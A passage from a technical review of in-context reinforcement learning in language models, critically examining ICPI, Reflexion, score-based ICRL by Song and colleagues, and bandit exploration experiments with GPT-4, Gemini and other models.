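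Four smaller models (GPT-J, InCoder, OPT-30B and a smaller Codex model) learned nothing except on the chain task. Size probably mattered, but the models also had different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

Two of the baselines are especially informative because each removes a different half of the system. One, called "No arg max", removes the choice of the best action. It acts at random until it has succeeded three times, then shows the model only successful attempts and takes whatever action the model produces. This can work when random play succeeds fairly often. In the alien game, it had seen only one or two full successes by the end of training, whereas ICPI first learned to shoot one alien and then built on that to shoot both. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of choosing the best action, since this baseline also gets its examples differently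 and has to be told what counts as a success.

The other baseline, "Matching Model", keeps the rollouts and the maximisation but replaces the language model with a search through the store for an identical earlier step. If it finds none, the rollout stops. In the example above, it could not predict the effect of moving left in state 5. It too failed to learn good policies on all six tasks, as did a standard learning algorithm that keeps a separate value for every state and action.

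The researchers included hints in the prompts. In chain, the prompt stated whether each state was equal to 4, the goal. Without such hints, ICPI no longer did as well across all the tasks. The researchers also describe Codex as having no prior knowledge of the tasks. That is probably true of each task as a whole, but Codex was trained on a great deal of Python, which surely included functions called "left" that subtract one from a position.

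### Who does the reinforcement learning?

The language model in ICPI predicts by completing patterns. It predicts the effect of an action, such as moving left, from examples of that action, and it predicts the player's next action from examples of past play. The examples of past play contain states and actions but no rewards, so they give the model no basis for favoring good actions over bad ones. The examples used to predict rewards do include them, but the model isn't prompted to maximize reward. The code does that by chaining the predictions together, adding up the predicted rewards for each possible action and choosing the action with the highest total.

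So ICPI should pass the reward-swapping test almost by construction. If someone reversed the rewards in the store and the model continued the new pattern, the code would choose actions that lead to what used to count as failure. The causal role of reward is much clearer here than in the Werewolf study, but mostly because of one line of code.

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, distinguish language models that implement a reinforcement learning algorithm from a reinforcement learning algorithm implemented with language models. ICPI is the second kind, despite the title of the 2022 paper. The system as a whole still fits the behavioural definition of in-context reinforcement learning (ICRL). But it is not evidence for the stronger hypothesis that a single pass through the network runs a reinforcement learning algorithm, because ICPI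 does not need any single pass to do so. Song and colleagues consider this hypothesis the only plausible explanation of in-context improvement in specially trained networks.

### Where the predictions fail

ICPI can only plan towards rewards it has already received. Arumugam and Griffiths ran it with GPT-4o, a far stronger model than Codex, on a combination lock with three different digits. There are 720 possible codes, the player gets eight attempts, and only the right code earns a reward. After each digit, the player learns whether it is in the right place, belongs elsewhere in the code or isn't in it. A person would use these clues to narrow down the code. ICPI received only zero rewards, so it had no basis for preferring any action and played at random. It also did this in the word-guessing game Wordle, for the same reason.

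A different algorithm built from language models worked better. One copy of the model keeps a written record of what is known and what is still uncertain, another uses it to propose a plausible code, and a third acts as if that code were correct. GPT-4o could evidently use the clues when the algorithm prompted it appropriately.

Long rollouts are also prone to error. If each predicted step is right with probability 0.95, independently of the rest, an eight-step future is entirely right with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Choosing the highest predicted value makes the problem worse. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes how a planner can exploit its model's errors and assign a high value to a future that could never happen. In chain, if the model wrongly predicts a reward for trying in state 6, the code will act on that mistake. ICPI can at least correct it afterwards,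 because the failed attempt enters the store.

### Later planners of the same design

*Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Pouplin and colleagues, 2025) describes LWM-Planner, the closest successor to ICPI. After each episode, the model extracts short facts from what happened, such as the position of a hole in the ice. The software keeps the facts that make the model's predictions about that same episode more accurate. It then includes them in the prompt when the model proposes actions, predicts their results and estimates how good the resulting situations are. Code searches a few steps ahead and takes the action with the highest estimated value. As in ICPI, the model's weights never change. But ICPI plays each imagined game to its end by imitating past play, whereas LWM-Planner stops early and uses the model's estimate of the value of the situation reached.

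Holt and colleagues compared it with agents that lacked one or both of its main parts. These are average total rewards:

| Agent | Frozen lake | Crafting game | Household task A | Household task B | Household task C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither facts nor search | −265.2 | 92.0 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 12.5 |
| Search without facts | −56.2 | 51.4 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Facts without search | 20.2 | 149.7 | 4.7 | 15.5 | 10.6 |
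| Facts and search | 31.8 | 150.3 | 21.3 | 22.9 | 19.5 |

The facts account for nearly all of the gain on the lake and in the crafting game. Search seems to add something on the household tasks, but the margins of error are wide (21.3 ± 9.5 on task A), and the paper gives the number of runs as ten in one place and three in another. The row for search without facts shows results from a separate published method, so it isn't an exact ablation. That method did worse than the plain agent on four of the five tasks, as one would expect if planning with bad predictions is worse than not planning.

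However, better predictions do not guarantee better play. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces WorldEvolver. Much like ICPI, it retrieves stored past steps with similar actions, which a frozen model uses to predict the next observation. The share of observations that Gemma-4-26B predicted exactly rose from 3.6% to 52.9% in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and from 0.4% to 51.6% in ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science tasks.

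The predictions had little effect on play. An agent using the same model completed 23.9% of 134 ALFWorld tasks within five trials without predictions and 26.1% with them, a difference of three tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, predictions helped in two of four settings and hurt in the other two, and the confidence intervals overlapped in all four. When the researchers erased the memory before each task, Gemma's success rate fell by at most about one percentage point.

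This may be because WorldEvolver shows the agent one predicted step and lets it decide how to respond, whereas ICPI uses code to compare complete futures and choose the best. Zhang and colleagues offer two other explanations. An agent can often recover from a wrong prediction once it observes the actual result, and a strong model can already predict what most household actions do.

The basic loop is still in use. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) applies it to AI research: a frozen model predicts the outcomes of proposed experiments from records of earlier ones, and the system adds the real outcomes of a few top-rated proposals to those records. Other methods, such as *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026), train the predictor instead of keeping it frozen. *In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation* (Van der Merwe and Jha, 2025) describes a robotics method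 that shares ICPI's initials but works without predicting what will happen. Its model reads examples of robot movements with their corrections and directly outputs a correction for the current movement.

### Assigning credit in hindsight

ICPI handles credit assignment by looking forward, since an action gets credit for the rewards that the model predicts will follow it. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) looks back from the end of an episode instead. Its aim is to estimate each action's advantage,

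A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the value of the state when the current policy chooses the action. A positive advantage means that the action was better than what the policy does on average.

The method, RICL, returns to each state in a finished episode. A second language model, the reflector, reads everything that happened from that point on, including the rewards, and writes advice for that one decision. The software adds the advice to the original prompt and checks how the probability of each action has changed. With π_0 for the policy before the advice and π′ for the policy after it, the estimate is

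A(s, a) ≈ β[log π′(a | s) − log π_0(a | s) + log Z(s)],

averaged over several episodes. Here β sets the scale, and Z(s) adds the same amount for every action in a state. Suppose the advice raises the probability of picking up a key from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers that of walking on from 0.5 to 0.2. The log ratios are about +1.10 and −0.92, so picking up the key gets the credit.

The paper proves that for any two policies, this formula gives the advantage under some reward function. But the proof also covers very bad advice, and the reward function may not be the one the task uses, so the accuracy of the estimates has to be tested. The researchers did this in a corridor of ten cells, where the player has to fetch a key at the left end and open a door at the right, and the true advantages can be calculated exactly. RICL's estimates were close to the true values with about 10 episodes, while averaging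 the returns of sampled episodes took about 1,000 to be as accurate.

That is a large saving, but a language model hardly needs the reward in this task, because it has already learned that keys open doors. The paper itself attributes the saving to knowledge from pretraining. Repeating the corridor task with meaningless object names would show how much of the saving remains without that knowledge.

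The advice also works best on the episode it came from. Over 1,000 episodes in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, the policy's accuracy in choosing the expert's action was 7.2% higher with advice from the same episode than with advice from a different one. This is useful for assigning credit, but an agent can't use the advice to improve its play in an episode that has already ended.

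The full system, RICOL, turns the credit into better play by updating the weights. It trains the policy towards the probabilities it produced with the advice in its prompt, while keeping it close to the old policy. On four BabyAI tasks, a model with 3 billion parameters reached results comparable to those of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with about a tenth of the experience PPO needed to train a language model of the same size. Some of the final performance comes from a later stage of training on the real rewards. Reflexion, which kept its weights fixed and put general advice into the next prompt, improved quickly and then levelled off. RICOL uses in-context learning to work out what to learn, but the lasting improvement is in the weights, so it falls outside ICRL.

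## Repeated attempts at puzzles and text-based tasks

Reflexion, the written-lessons method whose performance levelled off in the BabyAI comparison, dates from 2023 and remains a common baseline for systems that let a language model retry a task. In 2025, Song and colleagues dropped the lessons and gave the model only its past attempts and their scores. They tested this on arithmetic puzzles, simulated science experiments, story writing and competition mathematics, and concluded that the models were doing reinforcement learning in context.

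### Reflexion and the written lesson

Shinn and colleagues used an actor to attempt the task, an evaluator to judge the attempt, and a third model to write a reflection on the attempt and its evaluation. The actor's next prompt contains the latest reflections, usually no more than three. The cycle repeats until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the trials run out.

In the main test, GPT-3 attempted 134 household tasks from ALFWorld. With reflections, it completed 130 of them over 12 trials, a success rate 22 percentage points higher than the same agent reached without reflections. The agent without reflections serves as a no-memory control because it also retried the tasks it had failed. It stopped improving after six or seven trials, so more attempts alone can't explain the difference.

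It is less clear that the outcome taught the agent anything. In one task, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On its first attempt, it found a mug on desk 1, where there was also a lamp, then carried the mug to desk 2 and tried and failed to use the lamp from there. In its reflection, the model concluded that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it went straight to desk 1, took the mug first, contrary to its own advice, and turned on the lamp. Knowing the lamp's location helped, but the agent had already seen the lamp there on the first attempt, and the failure only prompted it to review what it had seen.

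A programming test shows more clearly what the outcome contributes. GPT-4 solved 60% of 50 hard Rust problems with a single answer. When it also wrote its own tests, ran them and reflected on the results, it solved 68%. With tests but no reflection, it still solved 60%. With reflection but no tests, it solved only 52%, because it had no way to check whether a program was right and kept editing programs that already worked. The test results therefore helped partly by signalling when to stop. These differences are small, since 8 points is only four problems.

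Reflexion made no progress on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find products that match a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials and concluded that the method cannot solve tasks that need a lot of varied exploration.

*Self-Refine* (2023) describes an even simpler loop, in which one model drafts an answer, writes feedback on the draft, and revises it with the feedback in the prompt. The loop needs no score from a game or checker, so it is a useful baseline for methods that use one. If the score gives the model information it lacks, those methods should beat Self-Refine.

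### Scores without lessons

Song and colleagues first posted their paper in May 2025 and published it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their method is direct ICRL with an instruction added to each prompt. The model gets either one score for its whole response or a score for each step, depending on the task.

The model can be instructed to explore, by giving a response "completely different for any steps" from every earlier attempt, or to exploit, by using the earlier attempts to earn a higher reward. ICRL Preset alternates between the two instructions. In ICRL Autonomous, the prompt always contains both, and the model picks one.

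Song and colleagues deliberately left everything else out. The software doesn't select the best attempts or discard the failures, and the only feedback is numerical. The numbers may come from a rule, the environment or the same model under a different prompt. When they come from the model, their reliability depends on how well it can judge its own work. *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that also accepts either external rewards or the model's own.

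### A puzzle with a score on every step

In the Game of 24, the player gets four numbers and has to reach 24 by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number exactly once. Song and colleagues took their 100 puzzles from *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), which introduced them as a test for language models. The puzzles are fairly hard. They come from places 901 to 1,000 on a website that ranks 1,362 puzzles by how long people need to solve them.

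The model, GPT-4.1, writes three calculations and then an answer. A second copy of GPT-4.1 judges whether the numbers left after each calculation can still make 24. It gives 3 for "sure", 1 for "likely" and 0 for "impossible". The answer line receives the sum of the three scores. Here are three attempts at the puzzle 4, 9, 10, 13 from a prompt that Song and colleagues published:

| Attempt | Calculation | Numbers left | Score |
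|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | 3 |
| 1 | 13 − 6 = 7 | 7, 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 × 7 = 63 | 63 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 + 4 = 14 | 9, 13, 14 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 + 9 = 23 | 13, 23 | 0 |
| 2 | 23 + 13 = 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | 3 |
| 3 | 19 − 13 = 6 | 4, 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 10 | 0 |

All nine scores are correct. In the first attempt, for example, 6, 9 and 13 could still have made 24, as (13 − 9) × 6, but 7 and 9 could not. The third attempt went wrong only in its last calculation, which could have been 4 × 6 = 24. A model given these scores need only keep that attempt's first two calculations and replace the last.

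If each attempt had received a single score, 1 for reaching 24 and 0 for missing it, all three would have scored 0, and the scores would not have shown that the third was one operation away from a solution. The step scores provide most of the credit assignment before the next attempt.

(The same puzzle also appears, with a different solution, among the five worked examples in the published task description. A model that received both texts could simply copy the answer, so these attempts illustrate the format and say little about learning.)

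### What the 90% counts

After 50 attempts per puzzle, ICRL Preset had solved 90% of the puzzles. The table below gives this result and the corresponding figures for ScienceWorld, where GPT-4.1 mini was the agent and the maximum score is 100.

| Method | Game of 24, puzzles solved | ScienceWorld, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 49% | 75 |
| Reflexion | 44% | 74 |
| Self-Refine | 47% | 83 |
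| ICRL Autonomous | 84% | 87 |
| ICRL Preset | 90% | 88 |

Every figure in the table is based on the best attempt so far. A puzzle that the model solved on attempt 12 and failed on attempt 50 counts as solved, so 90% is not the chance that the fiftieth attempt is right. The comparison with best-of-N is still fair in this respect, because best-of-N used the true checker to pick its best answer. ICRL Preset also has the highest success rate on the current attempt, although that rate rises and falls as the instructions alternate.

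The best-of-N figure is itself revealing. GPT-4.1 solved 6% of the puzzles with one short answer each. If every puzzle had a 6% chance of success on every independent attempt, 50 attempts would solve

1 − 0.94^50 ≈ 95%

of them. The actual figure was 49%, so the chances must be very uneven, with about half of the puzzles almost out of reach of independent sampling. On those, the model presumably makes the same few mistakes over and over. A record of past attempts could then help just by showing the model what it has already tried, whether or not the scores are there.

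The short answers are also a weak starting point. Under the task description, the model must give an answer and not try again, even if the answer is wrong. When Song and colleagues instead asked for a long chain of reasoning with retries, GPT-4.1 solved 47% of the puzzles in a single response, nearly as many as 50 short answers did. They ran that prompt only once per puzzle, so its performance over 50 attempts is unknown. Some of ICRL's gains may come from work the model could have done in a single response.

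ICRL also gives the model more feedback than Best-of-N does, with four numbers per attempt instead of one verdict. *Tree of Thoughts* gives some indication of how much step scores help on these puzzles. The older GPT-4 solved 4% with one short chain of reasoning, 49% with the best of 100, and 74% when ordinary search code used the model's own judgements of "sure", "maybe" and "impossible" to decide which partial solutions to continue. About 60% of the single chains had already failed after the first calculation, when a step score saves the most effort.

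In that system the code made the choices, as in ICPI, whereas in ICRL the model has to work out from the record which steps to keep. This difference favours the claim of Song and colleagues. But they didn't compare their method with a search that has the same step scores, and they didn't try the puzzles with one final score per attempt. Some of the 41-point lead over best-of-N therefore comes from the richer feedback, and we can't tell from their experiments how much. The lead over Reflexion is harder to attribute to feedback, because Reflexion wrote its lessons from the same scores and still solved only 44%.

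### Experiments in a simulated laboratory

*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a text simulation of ten connected places, including a kitchen, a workshop and a greenhouse, with up to 200 types of object and 25 kinds of action. It has 30 tasks from primary school science. In one, the agent has to find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. It picks up the fork, wires it into a circuit with a battery and a bulb, checks whether the bulb lights, and puts the fork in a blue box if it does or a green box if it doesn't. Each task has subgoals that earn part of the score, such as turning on the stove when something has to boil.

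A rise in the average score can mean only that the agent has learned to repeat one high-scoring action. In a prompt that Song and colleagues published, the task is to melt, boil or freeze some water. The agent earned 3 points for going to the bathroom, 66 for focusing on the water in the toilet and 2 for later turning on the stove, a total of 71. On the next attempt it repeated the first two actions and scored 69. Both attempts failed, and the agent never brought the water to the stove. However, Song and colleagues report that the share of tasks completed rose along with the average score.

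On best attempts, ICRL Preset leads Self-Refine by only 5 points. Song and colleagues report that it leads by about 20% on the current attempt once the agents have had enough trials. The larger gap may mean that ICRL Preset plays more consistently, since the table still lists 83 for an agent that reaches that score once and then does worse. The longer prompts cost more, but ICRL also did better than the other methods at equal dollar cost.

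As in ALFWorld, an old transcript is useful here even without a score, because it records which rooms hold the cups, which commands the simulator rejects and which actions end the task at once. The text often reveals success too, for instance when the simulator replies that the agent is now focusing on the water. Self-Refine's strong result is consistent with this. It summarises past attempts and adds comments, and although it had access to the scores of the attempt it had just finished, most of what it passes on is ordinary information about the environment.

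### Stories, contest problems and unseen abstracts

The other tasks mostly give a single score per attempt, so the objection about step scores doesn't apply to them. In the creative writing task, which also comes from *Tree of Thoughts*, the model receives four unrelated sentences and must write four paragraphs, each ending with one of them. GPT-4.1 scores each passage from 1 to 10 for coherence by comparing it with a fixed reference text about a sunrise. The scoring prompt doesn't include the four sentences, so the score doesn't measure whether the passage used them.

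For the final comparison, Song and colleagues used a separate automatic judge, AlpacaEval 2, which reads the assignment and corrects for the tendency to prefer longer answers. ICRL's passages won 93.8% of comparisons with best-of-N, 86.3% with Self-Refine and 59.5% with Reflexion. ICRL always submitted its fiftieth attempt, while Reflexion and best-of-N could submit the highest-scoring of their 50, so the comparison tested how well ICRL was writing by the end of its run. Its advantage over Reflexion, which turns the same scores into advice, was much smaller than its advantage over best-of-N. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from revising with feedback, whatever its form.

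The mathematics problems come from AIME and HMMT, two difficult American school competitions. Several openly available models tried them repeatedly, with a separate reward model scoring the answers. Song and colleagues report that ICRL beat Reflexion and Self-Refine in almost all cases, but it ties or loses in several cells of their results. The margins are also coarse, since one problem in a 30-problem contest is worth 3.3 percentage points. The comparison lacks a best-of-N baseline, which readers need most because a model that tries a hard problem dozens of times will sometimes get it right by luck.

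Another task was designed to separate learning from recall. GPT-4.1 mini received the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and had to write their abstracts. The reward was ROUGE-recall, roughly the share of the real abstract's wording that appears in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44, Self-Refine 0.45 and Reflexion 0.46. ICRL reached 0.59 after 200 attempts and was still improving.

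This is the paper's best evidence that a numerical score alone can guide a model. The model can't have memorised the abstracts, and best-of-N had five times as many attempts. The score is the only thing in the prompt that depends on the hidden text, so a model could use it to decide which phrases to keep, dropping those that don't raise it.

Recall is a weak reward because it doesn't penalize extra words. Suppose a real abstract has 100 words, and a draft of 150 words contains 44 of them. A draft of 300 words full of the field's usual vocabulary might contain 59, even if the model had no better idea of what the paper found. If the model learned from its scores that longer drafts earn more, that would still count as ICRL, but it would be much less interesting than learning the contents of an unseen paper. Either a fixed word limit or a run with shuffled scores would settle which of these the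 model had learned.

### Taking the rewards away

Song and colleagues tested five changes to their method on the Game of 24, creative writing and ScienceWorld, and plotted the best attempt so far.

| Change | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| Zero rewards | All attempts, every score set to 0 |
| Short context | Only the last three attempts |
| Exploration only | All attempts, no scores, always the exploration instruction |
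| Exploitation only | All attempts and scores, always the exploitation instruction |
| No instruction | All attempts and scores, no instruction |

Performance fell without rewards, and it also fell with the short context. The exploitation-only version did about as well as the two full methods, but the exploration-only version did much worse. Song and colleagues put most weight on this last result. They argue that if ICRL merely produced varied answers and kept the best, as best-of-N does, exploration without scores should have done as well.

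The argument is sound for best-of-N, but the exploration instruction is a poor control. It forbids the model to reuse any step from any earlier attempt. In the puzzle above, the third attempt was one operation from success, and a model that obeyed the instruction would have to abandon that attempt's two good calculations. The model can also run out of new steps. Four numbers make six pairs, and each pair allows at most six results (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients), so there are at most 36 possible first calculations. A model under this instruction will eventually do badly even if scores are useless to it, because it is not allowed to build on earlier attempts.

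Setting the rewards to zero is a better test because the instructions can stay the same. But a zero is still a score. It rates a promising first step no higher than a hopeless one, so a model that uses the scores may avoid the promising step. The resulting drop in performance would show that the model uses the scores, but it would overstate how much the true scores help. Shuffling the scores among the attempts, or hiding them while still asking for the best possible answer, would give a more accurate estimate.

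The effect of the short context has an explanation that doesn't involve reward. With only three attempts in context, the model has no record that it made the same mistake ten attempts ago. A longer memory should help any search, whether or not the attempts are scored.

Even so, the drop with zero rewards is hard to dismiss in the Game of 24, where the scores contain the information that the next attempt needs. The evidence that rewards matter is weaker on other tasks. Kwon and colleagues found that the model improved almost as much when rewards were flipped, random or missing. This was true on both ScienceWorld and programming problems, and even when they told the model to explore or exploit.

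### The duck test

Song and colleagues describe their case as a "duck test", meaning that if something looks, swims and quacks like a duck, it probably is one. They list five observations one would expect of a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model increases its reward, trades off exploration against exploitation, improves as the context grows, does worse with a short context, and does worse without rewards.

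Such a test can establish that the behaviour resembles reinforcement learning. If the rewards caused the improvement, it can also establish ICRL in the behavioural sense, which may be enough for someone who only wants better answers. Of the five observations, though, only the loss of performance without rewards is direct evidence that the rewards caused the improvement. A model that used its old attempts as notes and ignored the rewards would also improve as the attempts accumulated, get worse when most of them were removed, and earn a higher average reward over time.

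The duck test cannot show what happens inside the network. A person who has never heard of reinforcement learning could pass it with ordinary reading and arithmetic. After reading the three attempts at 4, 9, 10, 13 and seeing that 9 + 10 and 19 − 13 both scored 3, the person would keep those steps and try multiplying at the end. A language model might do the same, especially since its prompt contains the word "Reward" and explicitly asks it to get more. Song and colleagues also found that many of the network's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier text it draws on, respond to the reward labels, but a careful reader would respond to them too.

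The trade-off between exploration and exploitation is the weakest of the five. In ICRL Preset, the software sets the schedule for exploration, and the success rate rises and falls with it. ICRL Autonomous leaves the choice to the model, which is closer to what a reinforcement learning algorithm does, and it solved 84% of the puzzles, compared with 90% for the fixed schedule. But a model that received only the exploitation instruction did about as well as either, so these tasks may not need a deliberate balance. Testing whether a model can balance the two would require a task in which failing to explore hurts performance.

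## Bandit experiments on exploration

A bandit problem is about the simplest task in which a player who fails to explore loses reward. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". The player faces K machines, called arms, each with its own unknown average reward. In each of T rounds, the player pulls one arm and receives a reward, often 1 or 0, without learning what rewards the other arms would have given.

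A bandit avoids credit assignment. It also has only one state, so a choice never changes the situation in the next round and the player has nothing to plan. The only reason to pick an arm that looks worse is to learn more about it. In a contextual bandit, the player sees some information before each choice, such as a description of a person who wants a film recommendation, and the best arm depends on it. The player then also has to generalise, because the same person may never come back.

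### Regret and the confidence-bound rule

Researchers usually measure performance by regret, the reward a player loses by not choosing the best arm every time:

R_T = Tμ* − E[μ_{a_1} + μ_{a_2} + … + μ_{a_T}],

where μ* is the average reward of the best arm and μ_{a_t} is that of the arm chosen in round t. Suppose that the best of five arms pays out 60% of the time and the others 40%. Over 100 rounds, a player who always picks the best arm has a regret of 0, one who picks at random has an expected regret of 16, and one who never picks the best arm has a regret of 20.

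The usual standard of comparison is the upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB. It gives each arm a score,

average reward so far + √(C / n),

where n is the number of times the player has pulled that arm, and then picks the arm with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the player learns more about the arm. In theory C should grow slowly with the number of rounds, but the version that Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues used in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024) simply sets it to 1, which works well in practice. For example:

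| Arm | Pulls | Successes | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 10 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A greedy player, who always picks the option with the highest average, would pick A. UCB picks B, because four pulls are too few to rule it out. If B fails, its score drops to 0.4 + 0.447 = 0.847, and UCB goes back to A. If B succeeds, its score rises to 1.047, and UCB picks B again. With this kind of rule, total regret grows much more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round approaches zero.

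### An unlucky first pull

Now suppose that a greedy player tries each of the five arms once. The best arm happens to return 0, and one of the others returns 1. The best arm's average is now 0. The other arm's average will probably drift down to about 0.4, but it can never reach 0, because that arm has already succeeded once. The greedy player therefore never pulls the best arm again, however long the game lasts. The chance of this happening is

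0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴) ≈ 0.35,

the probability that the best arm fails multiplied by the probability that at least one of the four others succeeds. UCB recovers from the same bad luck. The unlucky arm has a score of 0 + 1 = 1, and a rival with an average of 0.4 falls below that after about three pulls.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this a suffix failure, meaning that the player never chooses the best arm again after some early round. They looked for it in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, mostly on the five-armed bandit just described. Their prompts varied in five ways, which makes 32 designs:

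- The arms were either coloured buttons or advertisements to show to users.
- The prompt either hinted at the need to balance exploration and exploitation or did not.
- The history was either a raw list of rounds or a summary with each arm's average reward and number of pulls.
- The model either named one arm or gave a probability for each.
- The model either reasoned in writing first or answered at once.

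They also varied the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Because GPT-4 was expensive, they tested it on the main task with only ten representative combinations, each for ten runs of 100 rounds. In the table, a run is a suffix failure if the player never chose the best arm in the last 50 rounds. Rewards are scaled so that 0 is the expected reward of a poor arm and 1 is that of the best arm.

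| Player | Suffix failures | Median reward |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 2% | 0.55 |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt but asked for probabilities | 0% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4, most successful prompt | 0% | 0.47 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 had a higher median reward than UCB even though half its runs failed. In the other runs it settled on the best arm very early, and 100 rounds were too few for the failed runs to outweigh these lucky ones. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended the game to 500 rounds, over 60% of the basic runs failed, and the average reward fell far below UCB's. Reward alone can therefore be a misleading measure of exploration in a short experiment.

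A player can also avoid suffix failure without learning anything. When GPT-4 gave probabilities, it kept choosing all the arms about equally often, so it never abandoned the best arm but did not exploit it.

Only GPT-4 avoided both problems, and only when it received the hint and the summary, chose among buttons at temperature 0, and reasoned in writing, with a reminder to do so at the end of the prompt. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4 throughout. On an easier bandit, with four arms and a much larger gap between the best arm and the rest, most GPT-4 prompts worked well, but mainly because greedy play usually works there too.

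Krishnamurthy and colleagues concluded that the summary was essential, which would be a problem for tasks that have no simple summary. The direct evidence that it was essential is thin. They ran the successful prompt 40 times with summaries and 40 times with raw histories, for 200 rounds each. Suffix failures occurred in about one run with summaries (3%) and five with raw histories (12%). Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in five, and the median reward was higher with raw histories (0.65 against 0.54).

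### When software does the arithmetic

*EVOLvE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) provides more evidence on summaries from a larger set of tests. The tests covered four Google models on 16 ordinary bandits, with up to 20 arms and 1,000 rounds, and on two contextual bandits based on real film ratings. Some prompts contained the raw history, and others contained averages and counts. A third kind gave both parts of the UCB score for every arm, so the model only had to add two numbers per arm and pick the arm with the largest total.

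They compared each model and method with all the others and counted a win only when its total reward was significantly higher. These are the win rates on the ordinary bandits:

| What the prompt contained | Gemma 9B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 10.5% | 27.7% | 45.5% |
| Averages and counts | 5.3% | 34.8% | 60.0% |
| Both parts of the UCB score | 4.1% | 32.2% | 59.6% |

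UCB won 90.6% of its comparisons. Summaries helped the two larger models but not the smaller one, and even Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed far behind UCB when the software had done nearly all of the work. Win rates don't measure how much reward a model lost, but other measurements suggest the loss was large. On bandits with 0-or-1 rewards, Flash with summaries had picked the best arm in 9.3% of rounds by round 100 and in 10.7% by round 1,000. UCB's share rose from 32.7% to 65.0%.

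In the contextual bandits, Flash won none of its comparisons and Pro won 7.1% when given raw histories. The reward depends on the person as well as the film, so a short list of averages can't summarize the history. When the software calculated the UCB quantities by regression and gave them to the models, Flash's win rate rose to 46.4% and Pro's to 64.3%.

Nie and colleagues also put five example runs of UCB into the prompt. On ordinary bandits, this raised Flash's best win rate to 50.2% but lowered Pro's to 56.4%. Training Flash's weights on UCB runs worked better, giving win rates of 65.6% on ordinary bandits and 89.3% on contextual ones. Training the weights isn't ICRL, but the result shows that a fairly small model can represent a good exploration strategy even if it doesn't use one by default.

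### Learning from "right" and "wrong"

Monea and colleagues obtained much better results on contextual bandits using raw text and no statistics. They turned five classification tasks into bandits. In one, Banking77, the model assigns a bank customer's question to one of 77 categories. It is then told whether its choice was right, but not which category was right.

Putting all past questions, answers and verdicts into the prompt barely worked. Performance improved greatly when the software kept only the correct answers and raised the temperature, so that the model guessed more widely. But accuracy was unstable and could suddenly collapse before recovering, which would be a serious problem in a system with real users.

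Their remedy, Stochastic ICRL, draws a new random sample of past successes for every question, including each success with a probability of 10%. Language models are sensitive to the examples in their prompts, so changing the sample changes their guesses and produces exploration without a high temperature. Accuracy rose more steadily on the three tasks with the clearest trends. On Banking77, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 6.2% to 72.2%.

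The feedback caused this improvement. When Monea and colleagues reversed or removed the verdicts, accuracy hardly rose above its starting level. With meaningless category names, Llama 3.1 8B still improved from 0.8% to 27.6% on a task with 150 categories, but again not without feedback. This is much stronger evidence for the role of reward than the duck test, because the researchers changed the feedback directly and used labels that the model could not interpret from its training.

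The software did much of the reinforcement learning. It discarded the failures and supplied the randomness, which left the model to imitate correct examples, something language models already do well. The method produces varied guesses and keeps the correct ones, whereas UCB directs exploration towards the most uncertain answers.

The models made poor use of negative feedback. In a task with 77 categories, "wrong" rules out only one category, while "right" identifies the answer, so a model would lose little information by ignoring its failures. Including them in the prompt hurt performance. A model that starts with an accuracy of 6.2% will produce about 94 wrong answers in its first 100 attempts, and each one pairs a question with an incorrect category. If the model copies these pairs despite the negative feedback, it learns to repeat the errors. Stochastic ICRL still learned with failures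 in the prompt, but less than without them. Monea and colleagues suggest that models may need to reason explicitly about their mistakes to benefit from them, which these models could not do because they answered directly. In experiments with falsified rewards, models also avoided failed attempts only weakly.

### Greedy choices and the gap between knowing and doing

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) found that written reasoning helps models explore, but not enough. The study tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model for 50 rounds on bandits with 10 arms. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter of the arms. With it, the model with 2 billion parameters tried 40% and the two larger ones tried 65%. The models mostly stopped trying new arms after ten rounds and kept to the best arm they had found. In longer games, models similarly settle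 on a strategy too soon.

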